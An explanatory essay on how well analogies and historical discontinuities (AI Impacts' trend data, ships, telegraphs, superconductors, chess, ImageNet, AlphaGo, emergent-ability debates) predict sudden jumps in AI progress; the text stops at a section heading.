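# How well analogies have predicted sudden jumps in technology and AI

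## What an analogy predicts and how a jump is measured

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on analogy. The forecaster picks something with a known history, such as flight or the atomic bomb, points out a similarity to AI, and infers that AI will develop the same way. People use analogies because a new technology has no long record of its own. Much of the argument is about pace, because governments and companies can follow AI's progress if it improves in small steps but may not be able to if it improves in a sudden jump.

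Five comparisons recur, including flight and climbing. Engineers built airplanes with fixed wings and propellers while much about how birds fly was still unknown. From this, Daniel Kokotajlo infers in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Sceptics prefer the comparison with climbing. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) repeats a remark by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened AI's early successes to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress toward the moon. Building a taller ladder is a similar comparison, because it also brings the climber closer to the moon without being a way to get there.

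People who expect AI to advance suddenly often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. Adding uranium to a pile does little until the pile reaches a critical mass, after which the reaction grows too fast for its builders to control. Similarly, added intelligence might do little until an AI can improve itself, and a great deal afterwards. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Katja Grace (2015) traces this version to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Another comparison is with human evolution. Humans achieve far more than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them, so AI might also improve abruptly as it nears the human level. The research group AI Impacts examines that inference in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). The last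 comparison treats the brain as a computer of known size. Kokotajlo uses it to set a milestone, the point at which developers can afford to train a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

### Source, target and the link between them

An analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with the case under discussion, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants too. Here the Earth is the source and the other planets are the target. Orbits, rotation and moons are the shared features, and life is the inferred feature. A disanalogy is a difference between source and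 target that breaks the inference. If life needs liquid water, its absence on the other planets would be a disanalogy.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows a similarity between the two cases, and each column shows how the features of one case are related, for instance whether having a moon helps a planet to support life. Reid's argument has several good similarities but says little about these relations, since Reid gave no reason to think that rotation or moons produce inhabitants.

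Neither adding rows nor requiring a more abstract kind of likeness is sure to fix this. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements look alike. By that definition, an airplane can be analogous to a bird even though it has no feathers. But shared structure can also fail to support a prediction. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", among swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", among line segments. Yet the fact that swans of the same color flock together gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

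More similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the ancient planet is the better candidate for life because the extra similarity is cold, which makes life less likely.

Hesse's remedy was to require that the relations within the source be causal. This is nearly right but too strict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between these properties and the attraction to points. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) therefore requires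 a clear relationship that can be generalized, which involves two conditions. First, something in the source must connect the shared features to the inferred one. This connection may be causal, functional or based on a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference between source and target at a point on which the connection depends.

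For forecasts of technology the connection is nearly always causal, so Bartha's demand is that the features AI shares with airplanes, bombs or brains be the ones that caused the outcome in the source. Kokotajlo's comparison is built to meet this demand. It holds that an engine's power-to-weight ratio determined roughly when powered flight arrived, and that the size of a neural network and the length of its training play the same role for AI. Flapping is then irrelevant, and so is any feature that is important to how brains work but that a machine can do without.

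Relevance also depends on what one wants to know. In the example from Robin Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), cost, weight and human effort help predict when powered hammers will displace an ordinary hammer, while texture and color matter for judging it as wall art. Hanson, an economist, was arguing with Yudkowsky. In a comment quoted in Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's position as being that nothing resembles advanced AI closely enough for analogy to help, so only causal modeling remains. Bartha's conditions narrow the gap between the two, because a good analogy already contains a causal model of its source. The dispute is then about whether that model transfers. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema, so this has to be settled by the facts of each case.

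Even an argument that satisfies both conditions may not be enough for a forecast. Bartha defends analogy only as a way to show that an idea is initially plausible, and so worth investigating. A forecaster needs a probability, and getting from plausibility to probability takes outside evidence, such as a record of past successes or experiments on forecasting by analogy.

### Whether, when and how suddenly

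An analogy can support three kinds of claims about AI: that something is possible, that it will arrive around a certain date, or that it will arrive gradually or suddenly. Each kind needs different evidence, and writers easily confuse them.

Kokotajlo's essay uses the analogy between birds and flying machines to illustrate two kinds of claim, one about possibility and one about timing. An imaginary optimist of the late 1800s reasons that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people can build winged machines that do the same. One working bird is enough to support this claim of possibility. The optimist then adds that flying machines should follow within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. This claim about timing needs much more support, because engine power must be the main obstacle, its trend must be measurable, and the remaining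 problems, such as steering, must be solved quickly. Kokotajlo considers the precedent of flight only weak evidence for the corresponding claim about when AI will arrive, and is far more confident that the brain's mysteries are a poor argument against an early date. Neither claim implies anything about how sudden progress will be, since the first airplanes could be barely useful even after engines passed the required ratio.

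Dreyfus's monkey cannot reach the moon by climbing, however well it climbs, but people reached the moon by other means. So the analogy, if it holds, counts against a method without showing that the goal is impossible. The chain reaction analogy concerns how suddenly a change happens, but gives no date. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes an imagined debate in which one scientist infers from the behavior of self-warming bricks that a critical threshold exists, but cannot say where it is. *The Tale* places AI developers in that position and predicts disaster "at some unknown point". Such a forecast is hard to refute, since a year without disaster is compatible with a threshold further on.

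### The size of a discontinuity

"Sudden" needs a measure before anyone can check it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend would have led one to expect, and expresses its size in years: how much earlier the progress came than it should have. For a trend that had been rising in a straight line, the calculation is

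size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been gaining 2 a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once has a discontinuity of zero.

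Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, so their past trend is exponential. If the measure had been growing by 1 percent a year, it would have needed about 29 years to go from 600 to 800, and the same development would count as a discontinuity of only 24 years. The choice of curve can greatly change the size of a discontinuity. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

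AI Impacts' researchers chose the curve by judgment, usually a straight line or an exponential, and took the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch that seemed to form one trend. They called a discontinuity moderate if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100, so the worked example falls just short of large. They called it robust if the earlier data formed a clear enough trend for the new point to stand plainly outside it. AI Impacts knew of only ten events that were both large and robust.

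Whether progress looks like a jump depends partly on the measure, so the choice of measure can be abused. Any new product takes the count of itself from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside. Narrow measures also jump more readily than broad ones, so someone who wants to find a discontinuity in AI can usually find a benchmark that has one. For example, miles traveled per dollar on one brand of scooter will show sharper breaks than miles per dollar on all scooters, which will in turn show sharper breaks than miles per dollar by any form of transport.

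### Jumps, changes of pace and thresholds

A jump in level is only one way progress can surprise people. The growth rate can also change and stay changed, with or without a jump. In a threshold effect, a smoothly improving quantity passes the minimum needed for some use, which makes a different measure jump. Every case in the table starts from 600. For the threshold effect, suppose the old trend is the range of a fleet's boats in miles, the islands already in reach have 1,000 square miles of land, and an island of 3,000 square miles lies 605 miles out.

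| Years elapsed | Old trend (also the boats' range) | Jump in level | Change in growth rate | Threshold effect: land in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 610 | 800 | 700 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 620 | 810 | 800 | 4,000 |

After the jump in level, progress goes back to 2 a year. In the next column, the measure instead gains 20 a year and has almost caught up within a decade. A careful observer with yearly data might never record a discontinuity in that column. The first year's gain of 20 equals ten years of progress at the old rate and took one year, so it counts as 9 years, which is below AI Impacts' minimum. After two fast readings in a row, AI Impacts would normally start a new trend. An observer who took no reading until year ten would compute a discontinuity of 90 years from the same history, because sparse records make a change of pace look like a jump.

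Real cases mix sudden jumps with changes in the rate of progress. Airspeed records had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set a new one. That record was a modest discontinuity, equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, but speeds then rose by 129 miles per hour a year.

The boats' range grew by 2 miles a year throughout, so anyone plotting it would have seen nothing unusual. An accurate trend line can therefore leave the important question open. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, also from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes how high a line will go from what happens in the world when it gets there. AI Impacts offers an economic counterargument. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 meters per second.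 Manufacturers stuck at 100 would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would barely change, even though bullet speed might jump. The argument is theoretical and assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. AI Impacts admits it doesn't know how well history supports the argument.

The essay *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes between progress that breaks from the previous curve, progress that is steep, and progress that takes little calendar time. A capability that has been doubling every month for years shows no discontinuity, but it could still give one company a decisive lead if the company kept its work secret for a few months.

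### Four questions for each comparison

1. **What did someone predict, who was it, and when?** The prediction has to be definite enough to fail, and it has to come before the outcome. Kokotajlo guessed that engine power had set the date of flight before collecting the data on engines, and the data agreed. That is a real test of the history of flight, but it came more than a century too late to count as a forecast of it.

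2. **Was the history of the source as told?** Popular memory can merge separate events. Grace notes that nuclear weapons involve two kinds of suddenness: the leap in explosive power per unit of weight when they replaced chemical explosives, and the change in a single pile of uranium as it passes critical mass. The comparison with self-improving AI concerns the pile. Someone who remembers only that the bomb was sudden may apply the wrong one to AI.

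3. **Does AI share the mechanism?** This is Bartha's second condition. In the case of human evolution, AI Impacts objects that natural selection was not aiming at the activities in which humans excel, such as science. AI developers can aim at them directly and may therefore pass through intermediate stages that evolution skipped. If the objection is right, it is a disanalogy at exactly the point on which the inference depends.

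4. **What has happened in AI?** The answer has to concern the same kind of claim as the prediction. Rapid progress does not confirm a forecast of a jump, and a missed date does not show that the thing is impossible. A forecast can also come true for reasons unrelated to its analogy, so a correct outcome counts in favor of the comparison only if the mechanism carried over too.

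## How often technologies have jumped

A count of past jumps gives forecasters a starting estimate for AI before they consider any particular analogy. AI Impacts compiled such a count between 2015 and 2020. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They found around ninety candidates, but had not finished investigating about fifty of them when they published.

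For each candidate, the researchers needed a measure with a historical record, and a single invention can be measured in many ways. A new cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, might change the weight of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. The researchers favored measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find clear data. They skipped measures that jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

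The researchers reassessed the past trend at each new data point. They usually treated doubtful cases as exponential and made little effort to find better-fitting curves. Many of the figures came from Wikipedia and other secondary sources. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expects plenty of small errors but would be surprised if corrections changed the list of large and robust events by more than three entries.

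### The count

The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. There were 88 such discontinuities, including 39 of 100 years or more. Most came from records so sparse or noisy that the new point was not very surprising, and only 14 of the 39 were also robust. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can break several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, counts three times, under three slightly different definitions of the tallest structure.

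| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery) | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
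| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

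Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity in their recorded history. The average trend had about one per thousand years. These jumps still accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, because each one made at least a century of progress in a single step.

A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a given measure will jump next year is about 0.1 percent. For the chance that AI will go from its present level to some higher one in a single jump, the starting estimate is nearer 14 percent, because that question is about the share of progress that happens in jumps.

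AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound. People suggested technologies that they believed had jumped, and researchers then looked for measures that would show it, so unremarkable trends had little chance of being included. However, the researchers studied certain trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The yearly rate also depends heavily on how the trends are combined. It is an average of the separate trends' rates. Pooling all the years instead gives only about 0.02 percent a year, even counting discontinuities of every size, because a few records begin thousands of years ago with hardly any data.

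### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The figure of about 400 years for the *Great Eastern* assumes exponential growth. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship, launched in 1858, to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling. It had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. There is no long record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. This is reasonable, because three years before the launch, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

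The measure is tonnage, an old estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. The record for warships rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, which is exponential growth of about 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* came to 22,990 tons, three years later. For an exponential trend, the size of the discontinuity is the natural logarithm of the increase, divided by the growth rate, less the years elapsed:

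size in years = ln(22,990 ÷ 3,853) ÷ 0.00426 − 3 = 416

The growth was not steady, however. It quickened after about 1800, and a hyperbola fits the whole record better. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line. The line reaches zero in about 1869, at which point the curve predicts infinitely large ships. The same ship and the same navy therefore give very different answers:

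| Assumed growth of earlier ships | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|
| Straight line since 1637 | about 1,790 |
| Exponential since 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential since 1804 | about 210 |
| Hyperbola | 11 |

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the curve allows a ship of any size by 1869. No ship launched in 1858 can therefore be more than 11 years early, and one a hundred times larger would have scored the same. (The limit is 13 years if size is measured by weight instead of tonnage.) The hyperbola also failed as a forecast almost at once. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899, or in gross tonnage until 1901. So the ship was far larger than builders could use, although a forecaster in 1857 who had only the warship record might well have chosen the hyperbola.

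The size of a jump also depends on how it is measured. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* compares ships by length. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and the study puts the discontinuity at about 40 years, the time until another ship exceeded its length. The same study finds that Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead of the trend in record times for traveling around the Earth, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts as an equal step.

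A jump on this scale did not make the ship useful. Its owners expected $700,000 from the first American voyage but took in $120,000. After years of losses, they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

### The telegraph and the superconductor

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures this as a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, for a message of 140 characters. That length was an arbitrary choice, and it affects the result. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

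The cable was also short-lived. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer raised the voltage to compensate and destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. Lasting service began only in 1866, when the *Great Eastern* laid a second cable.

The second cable was a far greater improvement than the first. The first raised the effective speed of a short message from 14 knots to about 455 in 1858, and the second raised it to about 35,000 in 1866. Yet the second jump equals fewer years of progress at the past rate, 1,335, because the first cable had raised that rate from about 0.2 knots a year to about 26. Ranking jumps by their size in years therefore places a breakthrough lower when it follows another breakthrough.

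Telegraphs already worked on land, so the jump was sudden partly because the measure was narrow, as AI Impacts had expected. Part of the jump also resembles a threshold effect, because an unfinished cable can't carry messages.

The jump in superconductors was different because it came from a discovery that theory had seemed to rule out. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, found in 1911, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Researchers raised the record slowly over the next 75 years, and most understood the accepted theory to set a limit of around 30 kelvin. In 1986 an unexpected class of ceramics superconducted at 35 kelvin, and a year later a related ceramic did so at 93. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the gain of 58 kelvin in one year equaled about 140 years of progress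 at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also reports that the growth rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. At ordinary pressure, the faster pace was brief. The record reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and then stood for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. James (2026), in *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*, gives the new figure as 151 kelvin. The record therefore rose 18 kelvin in 33 years, or about 0.55 a year, which is not much faster than before 1986. Extrapolating from the late 1980s would have produced forecasts that were far too high.

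### Famous inventions without a clear jump

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to ten years of progress, despite penicillin's reputation for having conquered the disease overnight. The sharpest drop equalled about five years of progress and came around 1940, two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by around 80 percent over fifteen years, also without a sudden break, though the record starts only in 1941.

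Even as a cure, penicillin may have been no better than the drugs before it. Treatment with arsenic and bismuth reportedly cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it, but it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days. Its great advantage was therefore that patients could tolerate the treatment, and there are no yearly figures on that. It also wasn't the first great advance of its kind, since the arsenic drug Salvarsan, nicknamed the "magic bullet", had replaced mercury in 1910.

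The data on book production are too coarse to show whether the printing press caused a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates of European output at intervals of fifty or a hundred years. Two discontinuities follow the press, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but there are others of similar size in the centuries before it, when scribes copied books by hand. Book prices fell sharply after the press, but they had apparently done the same not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The effect on the growth rate is clearer, as book production doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

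Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a weaker example of a sudden jump than its fame suggests. Using dubious data, AI Impacts estimates that it put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend. Two obscure improvements, in 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, probably because records of earlier machines are missing. American cotton production grew just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years afterwards.

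An invention can thus transform a field without a visible jump in the historical data. Poor data may hide some real jumps, but the cases of penicillin and the cotton gin show that people often mistakenly credit one famous invention with a whole period of rapid improvement.

### Where jumps cluster

Discontinuities were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this type had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. Six trends were closer to measures of a product's overall performance, such as the cotton cleaned per worker per day, and these had two discontinuities in total, neither large. Trends in the size of objects had the most discontinuities, with more than five each.

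A likely reason is that a builder can increase one feature by sacrificing others or by spending more. Rick Korzekwa notes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that many record ships and buildings needed no great change in methods or materials, only someone with the means and desire to build them. Overall performance is harder to raise this way because the sacrifices reduce it. The pattern could still be a result of which jumps are easiest to find. Features are easy to measure, and Grace warns that outside observers may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend than in others.

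A sudden jump may be a reason to expect more fast progress. By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the link comes from the method, since sparse records make a change in growth rate look like a jump. The fast period can also end within a few years, as it did with the superconductor.

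There were more jumps after 1800 than before, perhaps because the records are better, but jumps have not obviously become more frequent since then. Nine events since 1900 caused large or moderate robust discontinuities, and seven of those had happened by 1960. The ten largest events are less varied than their number suggests, because four concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

### A less selective sample

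Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to remove the bias toward jumps by starting from a list that other people had made for another purpose. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology and read up on each one. Sempere judged that progress had been discontinuous for 19, perhaps discontinuous for 13, and probably not discontinuous for 18. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24 percent of the sample, seemed "big".

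These judgments did not rest on measured trends. To compare them with AI Impacts' results, Sempere assumed that about a third of the big discontinuities would prove large and robust on closer study. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent, against AI Impacts' 32 percent. One would expect this difference if AI Impacts' sample included too many technologies that jumped. The assumed third is a guess, but it can be checked in a small way. AI Impacts had already measured eight of the fifty technologies, nearly all of which Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities, and had found jumps in three, all of them large and robust.

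Sempere thinks the robustness requirement excludes real jumps that lack good data, such as the printing press. The technologies that did jump took an average of 88 years to do so, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests a yearly chance of roughly 1 percent for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1 percent for one picked at random. The second figure equals AI Impacts' yearly rate, but the agreement means little because AI Impacts' rate is for particular measures, some of which go back to antiquity, rather than for whole technologies since the Industrial Revolution.

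Korzekwa instead studied what usually happens around a major advance. The first version of a technology is nearly always poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Improvement then speeds up. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Surgeons were using lasers to operate on eyes within eighteen months of the invention.

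Lesser-known advances also tend to come shortly before the famous one, as Salvarsan came before penicillin. Experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. The team behind the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, and that dispute led to the cable's failure.

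These patterns are impressions from cases that were mostly collected because they were suspected jumps, and Korzekwa estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. There are clear exceptions. The first nuclear weapons were usable at once, which Korzekwa attributes to wartime urgency, secrecy and scarce materials, and computer chips have improved smoothly through several changes of technology. If AI follows the usual pattern, an important new ability will first appear in a system that is not very useful, and a far better one will follow soon after. The first system would serve as a warning, though perhaps a short one. The pattern is harder to apply if AI advances mainly by enlarging existing systems, because there may be no identifiable first version.

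### From past technologies to AI

Only two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, concern AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. The other 36 are relevant only if AI belongs in the same reference class as ships, bridges and explosives. Even then, the starting estimate is high if one treats an AI system's score on a narrow test as a product feature, and much lower if one treats AI's general usefulness as overall performance.

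Measuring jumps in calendar years also makes them rare in any fast-moving field. If a measure of AI doubles every year, a tenfold leap equals just over three years of progress. A ten-year discontinuity would require a thousandfold gain in one step, and a hundred-year discontinuity a gain of about 10³⁰. AI could therefore change in ways everyone found abrupt without adding an entry to a list like AI Impacts'.

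The size of a technological jump is a poor guide to its consequences. The steamship *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of an exponential trend but lost money, while the printing press changed Europe without a clear jump in the historical record. A government needs to know how quickly AI's effects will arrive to judge whether it will have time to react, but neither AI Impacts nor Sempere measured this speed.

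Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less often when more people are working directly to improve them. If so, the heavy investment in AI would make a jump less likely than the historical rate suggests.

Sempere estimates a 30 percent chance that AI will show a large and robust discontinuity, with a chance of about 2 percent a year if one is going to occur. The 30 percent figure is three times the one for an average technology, an adjustment Sempere says came from forecasting experience and not from any principled method. Sempere also suggests that historical rates may apply only as long as humans do the research. No technology in either sample contributed to its own development, so neither sample can show what happens when one does.

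## How smooth AI progress has been

Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' count had a jump equal to ten years of progress at its earlier pace, even though each includes a famous breakthrough. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-labeling contest by a wide margin, and its win led most of the field to adopt its methods.

### Chess, image recognition and Go

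The chess data come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another in thousands of games on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives each one's chance of winning, so 100 points means the same thing anywhere on the scale. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress at the earlier rate. A new program, Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. The jump on the Swedish list was larger than the jump on other lists, which had kept their old hardware, by roughly the same amount, so much of it came from the faster computers.

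The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, so its data do not cover Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The smooth line is good evidence that ordinary chess software improved steadily, but it can't show how far ahead of its time Deep Blue was.

The data on image recognition cover a much shorter period. In the annual ImageNet competition, research teams wrote programs to label photographs. The best program mislabeled 28.2 percent of images in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet mislabeled 16.4 percent in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, the 9.4-point drop in 2012 would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was a jump of about 3 years ahead of the trend.

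AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this figure and two others. Cutting an error rate from 50 percent to 49 percent is probably easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent, so a researcher might prefer a scale on which each halving counts as an equal step. On that scale AlexNet was 4 years ahead of the earlier trend, and on a scale of one divided by the error rate it was 6 years ahead. Two earlier data points are too few to show which scale is right.

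AlphaGo is better known for suddenness than either. The Google DeepMind program beat the European Go champion in 2015, the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world's top-ranked player in 2017. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. If he is right, a modest technical advance can produce a large leap in ability.

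AI Impacts did not calculate a jump for Go, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measured how long programs took to cross the range of human skill. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than the best humans in 2017, so crossing that range took more than 30 years. There could still have been a jump at the end. By October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player in May.

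*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, allows a rough estimate of the size of AlphaGo's jump. It charts games between leading programs and humans of known rank, and measures strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board at the start. One amateur rank equals one stone. The leading program of 1997 played at about 6-kyu, the level of a middling amateur. By the start of 2016, one of AlphaGo's strongest rivals had reached about amateur 5-dan, ten ranks higher, so programs had gained roughly 0.56 stones a year. Lee Sedol's professional rank is four stones above 5-dan on the site's scale. A jump to that rank equals about seven years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than ten years if AlphaGo was two stones stronger than Lee.

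This estimate depends on considerably different rating systems and on programs that ran on very unequal hardware. Programs at one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in October 2015. Large companies had also begun to assign whole teams to a problem once worked on by a few amateurs. Go may have had a discontinuity of about ten years, but part of it came from a sudden rise in spending.

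### How a measure can create a jump

Suppose an AI has to complete a task of 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. An improvement that looks like nine points when measured on single steps therefore looks like a change from a useless system to a useful one when measured on finished tasks.

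| Success on each step | Success on a 50-step task | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

The last column shows the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. This length roughly doubles whenever the error rate halves, so if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, the length grows exponentially without a jump. With the same steady improvement, the AI goes from almost always failing at a task of any fixed length to almost always succeeding within a fairly short time. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI never notices and corrects them. An AI that learns to check its work can improve faster than the table shows.

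Researchers have argued over this effect in large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with two- or three-digit numbers, and accuracy then rose sharply. If abilities do emerge this way, a larger model could turn out to have a dangerous ability that its developers had no reason to test for.

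Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Under exact matching, a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit, just as a 50-step task fails if one step fails. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. Larger tests also showed that the small models' accuracy was low but better than chance, where a short test had recorded zero. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They could also produce "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

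Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that the probability that models assigned to correct answers often improved while accuracy was still no better than guessing. But they objected that this does not explain why accuracy then rises, or at what model size it will.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues give good evidence that the underlying improvement is usually gradual, so a developer with the right measure can see it coming. But people who use AI often need the whole answer to be correct, since a program with one wrong line may not run and a proof with one false step is invalid. For them, the sharp rise in finished tasks is a real threshold effect, and forecasting it requires knowing both how fast the underlying measure is improving and how high the threshold is.

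### The change of pace in 2024

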